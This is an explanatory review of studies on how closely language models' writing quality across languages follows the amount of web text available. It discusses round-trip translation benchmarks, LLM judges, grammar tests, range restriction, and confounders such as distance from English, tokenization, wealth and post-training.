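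Probabilities may also be more informative in some languages than in others. Burkert and colleagues describe a 2023 study in which Jennifer Hu and Roger Levy found that models generally show more grammatical knowledge in their probabilities than in their answers to direct questions. In a preliminary experiment in Mandarin, however, comparing probabilities identified the right sentence about 60% of the time, while asking the model directly did so about 80% of the time. Hu and Levy suspected that models built mainly for English assign poor probabilities to Chinese sentences presented without context. If so, minimal pairs would underestimate models' grammatical knowledge in some languages.

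### Round-trip translation

Translating a sentence from English into another language and back makes a model write in that language, without requiring a person who reads it. Burkert and colleagues use the same model for both translations but make separate requests, so it can't see the original when it turns its Fijian back into English. Three smaller models, one each from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, then compare the two English sentences and score from 1 to 5 how much of the meaning survived. The researchers average the three scores and rescale the result to run from 0 to 1. German's 0.88 corresponds to 4.5 on the judges' scale, and Fijian's 0.29 to 2.2, close to the level at which a substantial part of the meaning is missing or wrong.

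These scores are comparable between languages because every language is tested with the same English sentences, and the judges always compare English with English, so they don't need to know Fijian. The researchers chose sentences whose meaning is easily lost. The correlation of 0.86 with data share is based on these scores.

To check the judges, three professional linguists scored 300 of the round trips in 12 languages. The judges' and linguists' average scores correlated at 0.78, and agreement was almost the same for languages with much, some and little digital text (0.80, 0.77 and 0.78). However, the judges were about 0.3 points stricter than the linguists for languages with much digital text and no stricter for those with little. If this holds in general, the scores understate the gap between these two groups by about 0.07 on the scale from 0 to 1.

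Like the judges, the linguists saw only the English sentences, so their check confirms that the scores reflect how well the meaning was preserved, but not that the Fijian was well written. The judges were also told to ignore differences in wording and style. Round-trip scores therefore measure preserved meaning, and fluency and cultural fit affect them only where a lack of either distorts that meaning.

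Harold Somers argued in 2005 that errors in the two directions of a round-trip translation can cancel out. A model could translate "raining cats and dogs" word for word into Finnish, which would baffle a Finnish reader, then turn the same words back into the English idiom and get a perfect score. A good translation can also score badly if the model mistranslates it on the way back. Burkert and colleagues accept that they can't rule out these problems, but point to later research in which round-trip scores rose with human ratings of the outward translation.

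Skorobogat and colleagues tested the objection with their own benchmark, *Lost in Translation*. It translates each of 200 English texts through a chain of four languages, such as Portuguese, Quechua, Spanish and Guarani, and then back into English. They wrote a second set of sentences full of idioms, ambiguous words and changes of register, the features that critics of round trips had worried about. Models ranked in nearly the same order on both sets. The researchers read the outputs and found that stronger models often kept the awkwardness of an intermediate translation instead of repairing it. These results are reassuring, but the rankings would also match if errors cancelled equally often for every model.

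The best evidence that round-trip scores reflect what readers want also comes from Skorobogat and colleagues. They made ordinary round trips through seven languages with the six model configurations they ran on INCLUDE, and compared the results with LMArena ratings. The rank correlation was 0.94, which for six items means that the two rankings were identical except for one swapped pair of neighbours. Only 6 of the 720 possible orderings agree at least this closely, so a random ordering would do so less than 1% of the time.

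But the correlation is across models, not across languages, and the seven languages were Chinese, French, German, Japanese, Korean, Russian and Spanish. It supports using round trips to choose the better of two models in well-resourced languages, but it doesn't show that Fijian readers would find a model's Fijian as poor as 0.29 suggests.

Starting from English also means that the test measures how well a model translates English sentences into a language, not how well it writes an original letter in it. As Burkert and colleagues acknowledge, some of the difference between Spanish and Japanese must come from Japanese being further from English, and their scores can't show how much. A language's similarity to English can therefore raise its score independently of data volume.

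### Language models as judges

Human raters are expensive, so researchers often ask a language model to rate texts without translating them. However, that model may have learned the language from the same scarce text as the model that wrote them.

Sinanta and colleagues had Gemini 2.5 Flash, a Google model from June 2025, score the fluency of the same texts that their human raters had scored. The table lists the languages from most to least digital text, following the study's grouping into medium-resource (Indonesian and Vietnamese), low-resource (Javanese and Minangkabau) and extremely low-resource (Acehnese and Hitu). The averages cover all the prompts and text lengths that the human raters saw.

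| Language | Human average (1–5) | Judge's average (1–5) | Rank correlation of judge with humans |
|---|---|---|---|
| Indonesian | 4.9 | 4.9 | 0.37 |
| Vietnamese | 4.5 | 4.9 | 0.39 |
| Javanese | 4.1 | 4.5 | 0.34 |
| Minangkabau | 3.8 | 4.4 | 0.47 |
| Acehnese | 3.3 | 3.9 | 0.69 |
| Hitu | 2.3 | 3.5 | 0.15 |

The last column shows how well the judge's ranking of texts within one language matched the human ranking. This agreement doesn't fall steadily as data get scarcer, and it was highest in Acehnese. The figure for Indonesian is low partly because nearly every text got close to full marks, which left few differences to rank. The judge did fail in Hitu, where its ranking was almost unrelated to the human one, although the two human raters agreed moderately with each other (0.49).

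The judge's overscoring follows data scarcity more closely. It scored Indonesian almost exactly as people did, the next four languages about half a point too high, and Hitu 1.2 points too high. Human raters put Indonesian 2.6 points above Hitu, but the judge put it only 1.4 above. A study that relied on this judge would rank the languages in roughly the right order but miss nearly half of the gap between the top and the bottom. The comparison covers six languages from one region and uses an older, inexpensive judge, so the size of the error may not carry over to newer models.

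*Exploring the Multilingual NLG Evaluation Abilities of LLM-Based Evaluators* (Chang, Gao and colleagues, 2025) compared ten models' scores with human scores on 500 texts in each of seven languages. Every model's scores matched the human scores best in English, German or French. Gemini 1.5 Pro's correlation with the human scores was 0.77 in English and 0.67 in Telugu, and the small Llama 3.1's was 0.50 and 0.32. However, each text had a version in all seven languages and kept the same human score in each, so flaws in the Telugu versions could explain part of the drop.

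Pokharel and Agrawal gave judges an easier task in 115 languages. They swapped a few words in half of the passages and asked two small models, with eight billion parameters each, whether each passage was good or bad. They scored the answers with the Matthews correlation coefficient, a common measure for yes-or-no tests:

$$\text{MCC} = \frac{TP \times TN - FP \times FN}{\sqrt{(TP+FP)(TP+FN)(TN+FP)(TN+FN)}}$$

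Here $TP$ and $TN$ are the numbers of bad and good passages that the model labels correctly, $FP$ is the number of good passages it labels bad, and $FN$ is the number of bad passages it labels good. The coefficient is 0 for guessing and 1 for perfect labeling. If half the passages are bad and the model mislabels good and bad passages equally often, the coefficient is $2p - 1$, where $p$ is the proportion of passages it labels correctly.

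Llama 3.1 scored 0.29 in languages with more resources and 0.11 in those with fewer, or very roughly 65% and 56% correct. Some languages allow a freer word order than others, so swapping words may do less damage in those languages. Even so, models this small are barely usable as judges in any language.

### Grammar questions with the hardest possible sentences

In the other half of Burkert and colleagues' benchmark, models judge whether a sentence contains an error. Three professional linguists per language wrote sentences whose correctness depends on rules absent from English, such as which case a Czech verb requires. A sentence qualified only if at least two of five test models misjudged it and the other two linguists confirmed its label. For each of 30 languages, the researchers kept roughly the 50 hardest sentences with an error and the 50 hardest without one.

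Of the 53 models, 29 scored at or below chance. The best two, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Fable 5, reached a coefficient of 0.36, or about 68% correct. These results are weak evidence about everyday grammar, because the researchers picked the sentences for their difficulty. They also evaluated five model configurations on 541 sentences that had misled at most one of the test models. Scores on those sentences ranged from 0.68 for GPT-5.4, which had scored −0.16 on the hard set, to 0.94 for Gemini 3.1 Pro.

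On the hard sentences, models missed real errors more often than they marked correct sentences as wrong. Burkert and colleagues think the training text is partly responsible. Native speakers make many of these errors, so they are common online and models learn to treat them as normal. If that is right, more text of the same kind would help little, because it would contain the same mistakes.

Recognizing errors is also a different skill from writing without them. Models that recognized errors well tended to translate well, but the correlation was only 0.56. The GPT-5 family was among the best at translating but weak at spotting errors, while Mistral's models did relatively better at spotting them.

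The grammar scores can't be used to rank languages. Each language has its own sentences, picked because they were the hardest available in that language, and there is no common scale of difficulty to adjust them to. Nearly all the models were at or below chance in Japanese and Polish, while most did better than chance in Nepali and Kinyarwanda. Ranking languages by these scores would imply that models know Kinyarwanda, which makes up 0.003% of Common Crawl, better than Japanese, which makes up 5.7%. The easier sentences don't solve the problem, because there are only 541 across 30 languages, or about 18 each.

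## How closely does quality follow data volume across languages?

The strongest published evidence that quality follows data volume comes from round-trip translation. Burkert and colleagues tested 53 models in 29 languages, running some models at several reasoning settings, for a total of 82 configurations. They averaged the scores of all configurations in each language and compared the averages with the logarithm of the language's share of Common Crawl. The correlation was 0.86 (95% confidence interval 0.73 to 0.94), and Spearman's coefficient was 0.85 (0.67 to 0.94).

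The scores come from the 50 sentences, out of 100, on which four strong models did worst. Portuguese (0.89), German (0.88) and French (0.87) are near the top. Fijian (0.29), Quechua (0.30) and Guarani (0.31) are at the bottom, and each makes up at most 0.001% of the crawl.

This is a strong relationship for such a crude predictor. If both quantities were normally distributed, a correlation of 0.86 would mean that the language with the larger share also had the higher score in about 83% of pairs. Even at the low end of the interval, crawl share would account for about half of the variance in scores (0.73² ≈ 0.53).

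### Related languages are partly the same evidence

An ordinary confidence interval is calculated as if each language were a separate piece of evidence. But Spanish, Portuguese and French all descend from Latin, have a long written tradition and have plenty of text online, so whatever raises a model's score in one of them probably raises it in the others. Together they probably provide less evidence than three unrelated languages would. This is a real concern because ten of the 29 languages are Indo-European.

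In one of several checks, Burkert and colleagues tested whether a single large language family was producing the correlation. They sorted the languages into 14 families plus Basque, which has no known relatives, then repeatedly drew 15 of these groups at random, with repeats allowed, and recalculated the correlation each time. If one family were producing the result, the correlation would collapse whenever that family was left out of the draw. But 95% of the results fell between 0.77 and 0.92. This interval is surprisingly narrower than the ordinary one, since allowing for related languages usually widens it. The method tends to understate uncertainty with so few groups, so the ordinary interval is safer to quote.

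They also replaced each group with its average, so that Indo-European counted once, like Basque. The correlation across the 15 averages was 0.89. Among the ten Indo-European languages it was 0.86, and among the other 19 it was 0.84. The Indo-European result is useful because these languages share an ancestor but have very different amounts of text, from German at 6% of the crawl to Assamese at 0.004%. With only ten languages, however, the true correlation could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.5 to 0.97.

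These checks rule out a single language family as the source of the pattern, but a cause that operates in every family, such as wealth, could still produce it.

### Maltese and other exceptions

Maltese makes up 0.003% of the crawl, the same share as Kinyarwanda, but scores about 0.74, far above the trend. The gap between the two languages also appears in individual models. GPT-5.5 at its high reasoning setting scored 0.88 in Maltese and 0.67 in Kinyarwanda. It also scored higher in Maltese than in Finnish (0.78), which has more than 100 times Maltese's share.

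Burkert and colleagues attribute this to Malta's membership of the European Union. Maltese is an official EU language, so professional translators have produced a large body of text that exists in both Maltese and English, and institutions have invested in the language for years. Such text is particularly useful training data for a translation test.

The models may have seen much more Maltese than its 0.003% crawl share suggests. Official documents are often PDFs, which Common Crawl's language counts leave out, and developers may have added Maltese text from other collections. In that case, quality could still follow data volume. But if a modest amount of carefully translated text is as useful as a great deal of ordinary web text, the kind of data matters as well as the amount. Nobody outside the companies knows how much Maltese the models saw, so the score isn't enough to tell which explanation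 is right.

Some languages do worse than others with similar or smaller shares. Albanian and Basque each make up about 0.05% of the crawl, but GPT-5.5 at the same setting scored 0.90 in Albanian and 0.75 in Basque. It scored 0.77 in Indonesian, which has about 20 times Albanian's share. The test may be part of the reason. Basque, Indonesian and Finnish use the same pronoun for "he" and "she", so a model translating a single sentence back into English often has to guess which was meant. A wrong guess can change who did what, and many of the hard sentences depend on that. More training text would not remove this ambiguity.

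### Similar patterns in tests of other skills

Other researchers have found that scores rise with resources, but most of them tested skills other than writing.

The benchmark closest to writing is MultiBLiMP, a 2025 collection of minimal pairs that test agreement, such as matching a verb to its subject. *Evaluating Metalinguistic Knowledge in Large Language Models across the World's Languages* reports that MultiBLiMP's creators tested 42 models in 101 languages and found that accuracy correlated strongly with a language's frequency in Common Crawl.

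The metalinguistic study, from February 2026, tests what models know about languages. Its multiple-choice questions, written in English, are based on 192 features from the World Atlas of Language Structures, a database covering 2,660 languages. One question is whether a language has a single word for both "hand" and "arm". GPT-4o, the best of the three models, answered 36.7% correctly on average, while always choosing the most common answer would have scored 53.9%.

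The researchers divided a varied sample of 100 languages into high, middle and low accuracy groups and trained a classifier to predict each language's group from eight features, including the number of Wikipedia articles, the amount of grammatically annotated text, language family, world region and similarity to English. The measures of resources were more informative than geography, family or social factors. Accuracy also rose with Joshi and colleagues' resource classes, with rank correlations of 0.73 for GPT-4o, 0.71 for Llama 3.3 and 0.60 for Gemma 3.

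This supports the idea that models know more about languages with more digital text, but it is weak evidence about how well they write in them. A model can learn that Finnish has many cases from an English grammar book, without reading any Finnish. Languages with large Wikipedias may also be ones that linguists have written a lot about. GPT-4o did best on Hebrew, at 70.2%, just ahead of English at 69.8%.

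Thellmann, Fromm and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Multilingual LLM Evaluation for European Languages*, used DeepL to translate five English tests of knowledge and reasoning into 20 other European languages. They list the average accuracy of the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 in each language next to that language's share of Common Crawl. They describe accuracy falling as the share shrinks, with exceptions, but give no correlation coefficient. Excluding English, their figures give a correlation of about 0.74 between accuracy and the logarithm of the share.

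The differences behind that correlation are small. Accuracy ranged from 65% in Lithuanian to 75% in Swedish, which scored higher than German even though German has nearly nine times the share of the data. Thellmann and colleagues suggest that Swedish and Danish benefit from text in English and other Germanic languages. DeepL may also make more translation mistakes in the smaller languages, which would lower their scores even if the model handled those languages well.

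*Glot500* (2023) found a much weaker relationship. It extended an existing model to more than 500 mostly low-resource languages and reported a correlation of 0.34 between the amount of text in a language and the model's performance. It concluded that no single factor explained the differences, and named writing system, related languages and model size as other influences. The model was an older type designed to analyze text rather than write it.

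### Why the correlations differ: task and model

Published figures range from 0.34 to 0.86, partly because the tasks differ, so the figures are not competing estimates of one number.

Thellmann and colleagues' figures show how much the task can matter, since the model, the languages and the crawl shares are the same throughout. The correlation between Llama 3.1's accuracy and the logarithm of crawl share is 0.86 on HellaSwag, which tests whether a model can identify the most plausible continuation of a short passage, but 0.12 on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. Estonian trails Spanish by 15 points on HellaSwag (64% against 79%) but is three points ahead on GSM8K (76% against 73%). Arithmetic is the same in every language, so a model that has learned it in English only needs to understand the question. Learning English helps a model much less with writing fluently in another language,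 so a stronger correlation is plausible for writing, although neither test measures it.

Researchers also differ in whether they report one model or an average of many. Burkert and colleagues' 0.86 is for the average of 82 configurations. Averaging cancels out the peculiarities of individual models, but it also hides large differences between them. The table shows the correlations for three of their configurations, calculated from their scores for each language. The third column covers only the 13 languages with more than 0.1% of the crawl, and the last gives the average rise in score when a language's share of the crawl is ten times as large.

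| Configuration | Correlation, all 29 languages | Correlation, 13 largest | Rise in score per tenfold share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral Small 3.2 | 0.94 | 0.79 | 0.19 |
| GPT-4o | 0.80 | 0.45 | 0.14 |
| GPT-5.5 (high reasoning) | 0.70 | 0.46 | 0.04 |

Data volume almost perfectly predicts the scores of Mistral Small 3.2, a small model. It explains only about half of the variance (0.70² = 0.49) in the scores of GPT-5.5, which tied for the best average score.

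One reason is a ceiling effect. A score can't exceed 1, and a few sentences probably lose some meaning in any language, so a strong model's scores bunch together below that limit. GPT-5.5 scored 0.91 in German and 0.92 in Icelandic, although German's share of the data is more than 150 times as large. Once a language is close to the ceiling, more text can't raise its score much, even if it improves the writing in ways the test doesn't measure. The 29 languages then differ less in score, and more of the remaining variation comes from peculiarities of each language and of the test.

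From Mistral Small 3.2 to GPT-5.5, the correlation falls by a quarter, while the slope in the last column, which is the rise in score for each tenfold increase in a language's data share, falls by nearly 80%. The slope, rather than the correlation, shows how much worse a model writes in a small language, and this gap is generally smaller in newer models.

### Why the correlations differ: the range of languages

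The choice of languages has an equally large effect on the correlation. Burkert and colleagues chose ten languages from each of three resource tiers to cover a very wide range. A study limited to well-resourced languages will usually find a weaker correlation even if volume matters just as much, an effect called range restriction. Height, for instance, predicts success at basketball well in the general population but much less well among professional players, nearly all of whom are tall.

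The size of the effect follows from a simple model. Suppose that quality is a straight-line function of log share plus scatter from everything else, $y = a + bx + e$. If $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of log share and $\sigma_e$ that of the scatter, then

$$r^2 = \frac{b^2\sigma^2}{b^2\sigma^2 + \sigma_e^2}$$

Now take a narrower set of languages in which log share has a standard deviation of only $u\sigma$, where $u$ is less than 1. The slope and the scatter stay the same, but the part of the variance that the line accounts for shrinks by a factor of $u^2$. Working out the new correlation $r'$ in terms of the old one gives

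$$r' = \frac{r\,u}{\sqrt{1 - r^2 + r^2u^2}}$$

A recent study supplies the numbers for an example. Guo and Sasano, in *What Determines Multilingual LLM Performance* (2026), ran round-trip translation in 37 languages, each with more than 0.1% of the crawl. The base-10 logarithms of their page counts have a standard deviation of 0.51. The corresponding figure for Burkert and colleagues' 29 languages is 1.49, so $u$ is 0.51 / 1.49 ≈ 0.34. Then

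$$r' = \frac{0.86 \times 0.34}{\sqrt{1 - 0.74 + 0.74 \times 0.12}} \approx 0.50$$

A correlation of 0.86 across the full range therefore falls to about 0.50 among well-resourced languages, and R squared falls from 0.74 to 0.25, even though volume affects quality in the same way. This makes Guo and Sasano's correlations, which ranged from 0.20 to 0.51 across six models, look much less like a contradiction of the larger figure, though most are still lower than the formula predicts.

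This comparison is only approximate, because the two studies differ in more than range. Guo and Sasano used open models with 7 to 32 billion parameters, and sentences from news articles rather than ones chosen for difficulty. They scored the results with BERTScore, which measures the similarity of two texts word by word, whereas Burkert and colleagues asked judges how much of the meaning survived. Any of these differences could change the scatter around the line, and the formula is valid only if the scatter stays the same.

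The table above gives a cleaner test, because only the set of languages changes between its two columns of correlations. Restricting the list to the 13 largest languages lowers the correlation for all three configurations, to 0.79, 0.45 and 0.46. The formula predicts somewhat lower values of 0.65, 0.37 and 0.28. With 13 languages, a correlation has to reach about 0.55 to be statistically significant, so someone who tested only GPT-4o or GPT-5.5 on these languages could easily have concluded that volume doesn't matter.

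Range can't account for everything, however. Thellmann and colleagues' 20 languages cover almost as narrow a range as Guo and Sasano's, with a standard deviation of 0.53, yet the correlation for Llama 3.1 was 0.74, well above 0.50. In the metalinguistic study, both noise and range affected the results. Its rank correlations with resource classes fell from between 0.60 and 0.73 in a sample of 100 languages to between 0.18 and 0.23 in the full 2,660. The database records only a few features for many of the added languages, so their accuracy scores are unreliable. Most of the world's languages also fall into the lowest resource class, so resources vary little across the full set.

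## What else could produce the correlation?

Languages with a lot of web text also tend to resemble English, use the Latin alphabet, have rich speakers and get attention from the companies that build models. If these things help a model write well, the correlation overstates the effect of data volume.

How much this matters depends on how each factor is connected to volume. A confounder affects both volume and quality, and so inflates the correlation. Wealth would be one if rich countries put more text online and also got better models for a separate reason. A mediator is affected by volume and in turn affects quality. The number of pieces into which a tokenizer cuts a word may be a mediator, in which case it is part of how volume has its effect. Factors that affect quality but have no connection to volume can't create a correlation and only scatter the points around the line.

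### Distance from English

Guo and Sasano tested the most obvious rival explanation, similarity to English, in the 37 languages of their round-trip translation study. They computed four measures of each language's distance from English, using grammatical and sound features from a database called URIEL+. Syntactic distance, which covers matters such as word order, predicted translation scores best. Across the six models, its correlation with quality was −0.60 to −0.72, compared with only 0.20 to 0.51 for data share.

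They then combined the two predictors into one weighted score, which correlated with quality at 0.70 to 0.74. For each model, they tried 101 weights and kept the one that worked best on the same languages they used to report the result. This inflates the correlation only slightly, since the standard correction for fitting two predictors to 37 points lowers a correlation of 0.73 to 0.71.

These figures alone don't show whether distance is a confounder. For that we need a partial correlation, which measures how closely two quantities follow each other among languages that are equal in a third. If $s$ is the logarithm of data share, $q$ is quality and $d$ is distance from English, then

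$$r_{sq\cdot d} = \frac{r_{sq} - r_{sd}\,r_{dq}}{\sqrt{(1-r_{sd}^2)(1-r_{dq}^2)}}$$

The missing ingredient is $r_{sd}$, the correlation between share and distance. It can be worked out from the combined figures, because the best possible weighted sum of two predictors has a correlation $R$ with quality that satisfies

$$R^2 = \frac{r_{sq}^2 + r_{dq}^2 - 2\,r_{sq}\,r_{dq}\,r_{sd}}{1-r_{sd}^2}$$

Solving for $r_{sd}$ gives between −0.12 and −0.16 for five of the six models. (Gemma's figures are too sensitive to rounding to use.) With −0.14, the partial correlation for Qwen3 8B is

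$$\frac{0.47 - (-0.14)(-0.61)}{\sqrt{(1-0.14^2)(1-0.61^2)}} \approx 0.49$$

This is no lower than the original 0.47. The last column of the table gives the same calculation for every model.

| Model | Syntactic distance | Data share | Both combined | Data share, with distance held constant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | −0.63 | 0.40 | 0.70 | 0.41 |
| Mistral 7B | −0.63 | 0.40 | 0.70 | 0.41 |
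| Gemma 3 12B | −0.72 | 0.20 | 0.72 | 0.14 |
| Qwen3 8B | −0.61 | 0.47 | 0.73 | 0.49 |
| Qwen3 14B | −0.65 | 0.41 | 0.72 | 0.42 |
| Qwen3 32B | −0.60 | 0.51 | 0.74 | 0.54 |

At least in this set of languages, distance from English strongly predicts quality, but it can't explain why share correlates with quality, because languages that resemble English have only slightly more web text than languages that don't. If share and distance had correlated at −0.6, the 0.47 would have shrunk to 0.16.

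Burkert and colleagues found that data share predicted scores about as well among the Indo-European languages, which are all related to English, as among the others. We would not expect this if kinship with English explained most of the correlation. But the 37 languages all have a fair amount of text, and the pattern could be different for languages with very little, such as Quechua and Fijian, which are also unlike English.

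Distance predicts scores better than volume does in Guo and Sasano's study, while volume predicts them well in Burkert and colleagues' study. Much of this difference again comes from the range of volumes each study covers. In a regression on Guo and Sasano's data that uses both predictors for Qwen3 8B, share accounts for about 15% of the variance in scores and distance for about 31%. The logarithm of share varies 2.9 times as widely in Burkert and colleagues' list of languages. If its slope stayed the same and it were unrelated to distance, its contribution to the variance would grow by a factor of 2.9² ≈ 8.4, to 63% of the new total, and the proportion due to distance would fall to 15%. This is a rough projection from one small model, but it suggests that distance matters most between languages that already have plenty of text.

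Another reason to treat the distance figures with care is that round-trip translation starts and ends in English, which puts languages unlike English at a disadvantage. Guo and Sasano also ran Belebele, a multiple-choice reading test in which the model doesn't translate. On that test, share was a stronger predictor than distance for five of the six models, though only just for one of them. Belebele measures comprehension, so the result can't settle the question for writing, but it is consistent with the translation step exaggerating the effect of distance.

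Phonological distance also correlated with translation scores, at −0.23 to −0.39, although the models worked only with text. It is probably a proxy for something else, such as language family or region, and syntactic distance may partly be one too. But there is better evidence that syntax itself matters. In controlled training runs, *When Is Multilinguality a Curse?* (2023) found that syntactic similarity between languages explained more than geographic or lexical similarity.

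Korean shows how hard it is to interpret the results for a single language. It makes up 0.75% of the crawl, more than Swedish or Danish, but Qwen3 8B translated it less faithfully than that share would predict. Guo and Sasano attribute this to how much Korean syntax differs from English, and Korean stops being an outlier once the prediction accounts for that distance. Burkert and colleagues expected Korean to do better than its share would predict, and put it in their top tier, because leading developers invest in it. Both effects may be real. If so, the investment either went into other models or was too small to make up for the syntactic distance in Qwen3 8B.

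### Tokenization and script

Tokenizers split text in some languages into much smaller pieces than in others. *Language Equality has a Price* (Hakimov, Osswald and colleagues, 2026) measured this for nine models in 30 languages, mostly European. English, Spanish, French, German and a few others needed 1.4 to 1.9 tokens per word, while Finnish, Estonian, Hungarian and Greek needed 2.6 to 3.1. A model that receives a word as three tokens has to learn how they fit together, and a training run with a fixed number of tokens covers fewer sentences in those languages.

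A researcher might therefore want to control for tokens per word as a possible rival explanation, but Hakimov and colleagues call it a symptom rather than a cause. Developers build a tokenizer from a sample of text, and a language that makes up little of the sample gets few whole words in the vocabulary. On this view, data volume affects writing quality partly through tokenization, so controlling for tokens per word hides part of the effect of volume.

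A made-up example shows how much could disappear. Suppose that raising volume by one standard deviation improves quality by 0.50 standard deviations directly. It also lowers the number of tokens per word by 0.60, and each standard deviation fewer tokens per word improves quality by 0.30. Then

$$\text{total effect} = 0.50 + (-0.60)\times(-0.30) = 0.68$$

A regression that includes tokens per word gives 0.50 for data volume. That is the direct effect, but a developer who adds text and retrains the tokenizer would get the total effect, 0.68. The formula for a partial correlation is the same whether tokens per word is a confounder or a mediator, so choosing between the two figures requires knowing what causes what.

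Differences in tokenization don't come only from data volume, though. In *Explaining and Mitigating Crosslingual Tokenizer Inequities*, Arnett, Chang and colleagues (2025) trained about 7,000 single-language tokenizers across 97 languages, using 300 megabytes of text and the same choice of vocabulary sizes for each language. They then counted how many tokens each tokenizer needed for the same set of translated sentences. The counts still differed widely between languages.

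Part of the difference came from spaces. Most tokenizers never join two words across a space, and languages use very different numbers of spaces to express the same content. Counts were more even across languages with tokenizers that could join words across spaces, and with those whose vocabulary size was chosen separately for each language. Retraining on translated text, so that the content was comparable, changed the counts by only about 1%. Arnett and colleagues also explain why tokens per word is a doubtful measure. Eastern Canadian Inuktitut, for example, has a single word that means "They wanted to catch a walrus". Finnish words also have endings that English expresses with separate words, so a higher count for Finnish doesn't necessarily mean worse tokenization.

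The writing system has a similar double role. It doesn't depend on how much text exists, but it changes how much a model learns from that text. In Devanagari, the script of Hindi, what a reader sees as one unit may be a consonant plus several vowel marks, each stored as a separate character. As Shani and colleagues point out, equal numbers of bytes or tokens therefore contain different amounts of language, so some of the apparent effect of script comes from measuring volume in the wrong unit.

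Nobody has established how much any of this affects writing. Arnett and colleagues did not train language models with their tokenizers. A separate study, *Evaluating Morphological Alignment of Tokenizers in 70 Languages* (Arnett, Hudspeth and O'Connor, 2025), tested whether models do better when tokens match the meaningful parts of words, as when "books" is split into "book" and "s". The match explained at most 2.4% of the variance in performance on seven tasks, and the relationship was slightly negative. The study had to leave out Arabic, Hebrew, Chinese and Vietnamese, whose words don't divide neatly into a stem and endings, so it provides little evidence about the languages for which tokenization might matter most.

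### Complicated grammar or few speakers

An older idea is that some languages are harder to learn from text. A Finnish or Turkish noun has many more forms than an English one, so each form appears less often. *Why do language models perform worse for morphologically complex languages?* (2024) reviews the evidence for this difficulty and calls it surprising, because children tend to learn rich but regular systems of endings early.

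Grammar is a possible confounder because many languages with rich word forms also have less text than English. In a 2018 study of 21 languages, Ryan Cotterell and colleagues found that models predicted text less well in languages with richer word forms. The difference largely vanished when they replaced each word with its dictionary form. According to Shani and colleagues, later work found a much weaker effect of grammar after controlling for tokenization or for how much of the language the model had effectively seen.

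*Community size rather than grammatical complexity better predicts Large Language Model accuracy* reports a wug test that directly compares the two explanations. Six models and 160 people formed the plurals of 30 invented words in each of four languages. A typical English prompt described a "sottle" that appeared in a garden, then another, and asked for the plural. The older model BERT failed almost completely, so the main analysis left it out. The other five models were most accurate in Spanish, followed by English, Greek and Catalan.

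The researchers fitted one statistical model that predicted accuracy from the number of speakers and another that predicted it from a score for grammatical complexity. They compared the two with the Akaike information criterion, which measures how well a model fits and adds a penalty for every parameter. Lower values are better, and the model based on the number of speakers had a value of 277.9, compared with 290.7 for the model based on grammatical complexity.

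That result is weak evidence because the 600 answers covered only four languages, which gave each predictor only four different values. Both predictors put English and Spanish ahead of Greek and Catalan. They differ on the order of the last two because Greek has the more complex grammar but Catalan has fewer speakers. Models did better in Greek, as the number of speakers predicts, but the difference was not statistically significant.

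The researchers also report that the best-fitting model combined both predictors and their interaction, and that it predicts higher accuracy for the more complex of two languages with similar numbers of speakers. With an intercept, that model has four parameters for four languages, so it can reproduce any set of four averages exactly. We therefore can't infer anything about a fifth language from the interaction.

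The comparison of Spanish with Catalan is more useful because their complexity scores are almost identical (0.413 and 0.421), yet the models were clearly more accurate in Spanish, which has about 24 times as many pages in Guo and Sasano's crawl figures. That counts against grammar as the explanation, but it doesn't show that data volume is the cause. Spanish also has about 60 times as many speakers, a far bigger market and more attention from developers, and the number of speakers could be a proxy for data volume, market size or developer attention. An earlier wug test cited in the paper found ChatGPT more accurate in German than in English, which neither data volume nor complexity would predict.

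### Wealth and the attention of developers

Hakimov and colleagues measured wealth directly. For each country where a language is official, they multiplied the country's economic output by the fraction of its people who speak the language, then added up the results. They compared this total with how well the nine models played 14 games in the language, such as describing a word without using certain related words. The models had to write to play, but they were scored on following the rules and winning, not on the quality of their prose.

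Seven of the nine were open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. Their scores rose with the economic footprint, with rank correlations from 0.22 to 0.78, though only the two highest were statistically significant. Their scores also rose with the amount of crawled text, with a correlation of 0.72. The scores of the two commercial systems, GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.8, had little or no correlation with the amount of text (0.03 and 0.06) or the economic footprint (−0.13 and −0.02). GPT-5.4 scored as well in Estonian and Latvian as in English.

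Hakimov and colleagues note that richer economies also produce more web text, so wealth and data volume overlap as explanations. If wealth helps models write good Danish only by putting more Danish on the web, then data volume is still what makes the writing good, and wealth explains why there is so much data. Wealth is a confounder only if it also helps in some other way, for instance by paying for dictionaries, expert translations or sample answers for post-training.

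The commercial results could mean that these companies have found another such way, that they have text that public crawls lack, or that the games are too easy for their models to show differences. GPT-5.4 scored above 85 out of 100 in 25 of the 30 languages, which leaves little room for data volume to affect its scores.

Post-training is the most plausible other cause of the correlation, since developers have sample answers mainly in large languages. In *Assessing the Impact of Language Disparity on Multilingual Linguistic Ability*, Chen and Jumelet (2026) used minimal pairs in 101 languages to test models from six families before and after post-training. In nearly every case, the models became worse at telling grammatical sentences from ungrammatical ones, and the decline was largest in the smallest languages. Among pairs where a pretrained model preferred the correct sentence by the same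 margin, the odds that post-training reversed its choice were 2.3 to 4.3 times as high in the languages with the least text as in those with the most.

That would add to the correlation between volume and quality, but the absolute numbers are small. The table shows average accuracy for the largest model in each family, with languages grouped by how much text they have in a corpus made from Common Crawl.

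| Text in the corpus | Languages | Before post-training (%) | After post-training (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Over 100 billion tokens | 7 | 97.9 | 94.5 |
| 1 to 100 billion | 38 | 93.9 | 89.9 |
| 10 million to 1 billion | 20 | 83.2 | 79.0 |
| 10 million or fewer | 36 | 65.3 | 62.5 |

The gap between the top and bottom groups was 32.5 points before post-training and 32.0 after, so uneven post-training can't be its main source. The bottom group did lose a larger fraction of its margin above the 50% chance level than the top group. The test covers only grammatical agreement, and a habit like slipping into English phrasing could depend much more on post-training.

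Developers also decide what goes into pretraining. Burkert and colleagues say that some labs leave a language's data out entirely while others deliberately invest in it. Hakimov and colleagues looked for signs of such choices in three models made in China. Chinese was the best of 30 languages for Qwen3.6 and GLM-5.2, but only the tenth best for DeepSeek-V4-Pro. For GLM-5.2, Chinese led Greek by 1.4 points, but that lead may not be real, because the researchers estimate that Chinese gains two to six points from skipping one of the hardest games. For Qwen3.6, the lead was about six points. Chinese made up an estimated seven times as large a share of the training data for the older Qwen 3 as for Gemma 3, so investing in a language may simply mean training on more data in it, which a crawl-based estimate misses.

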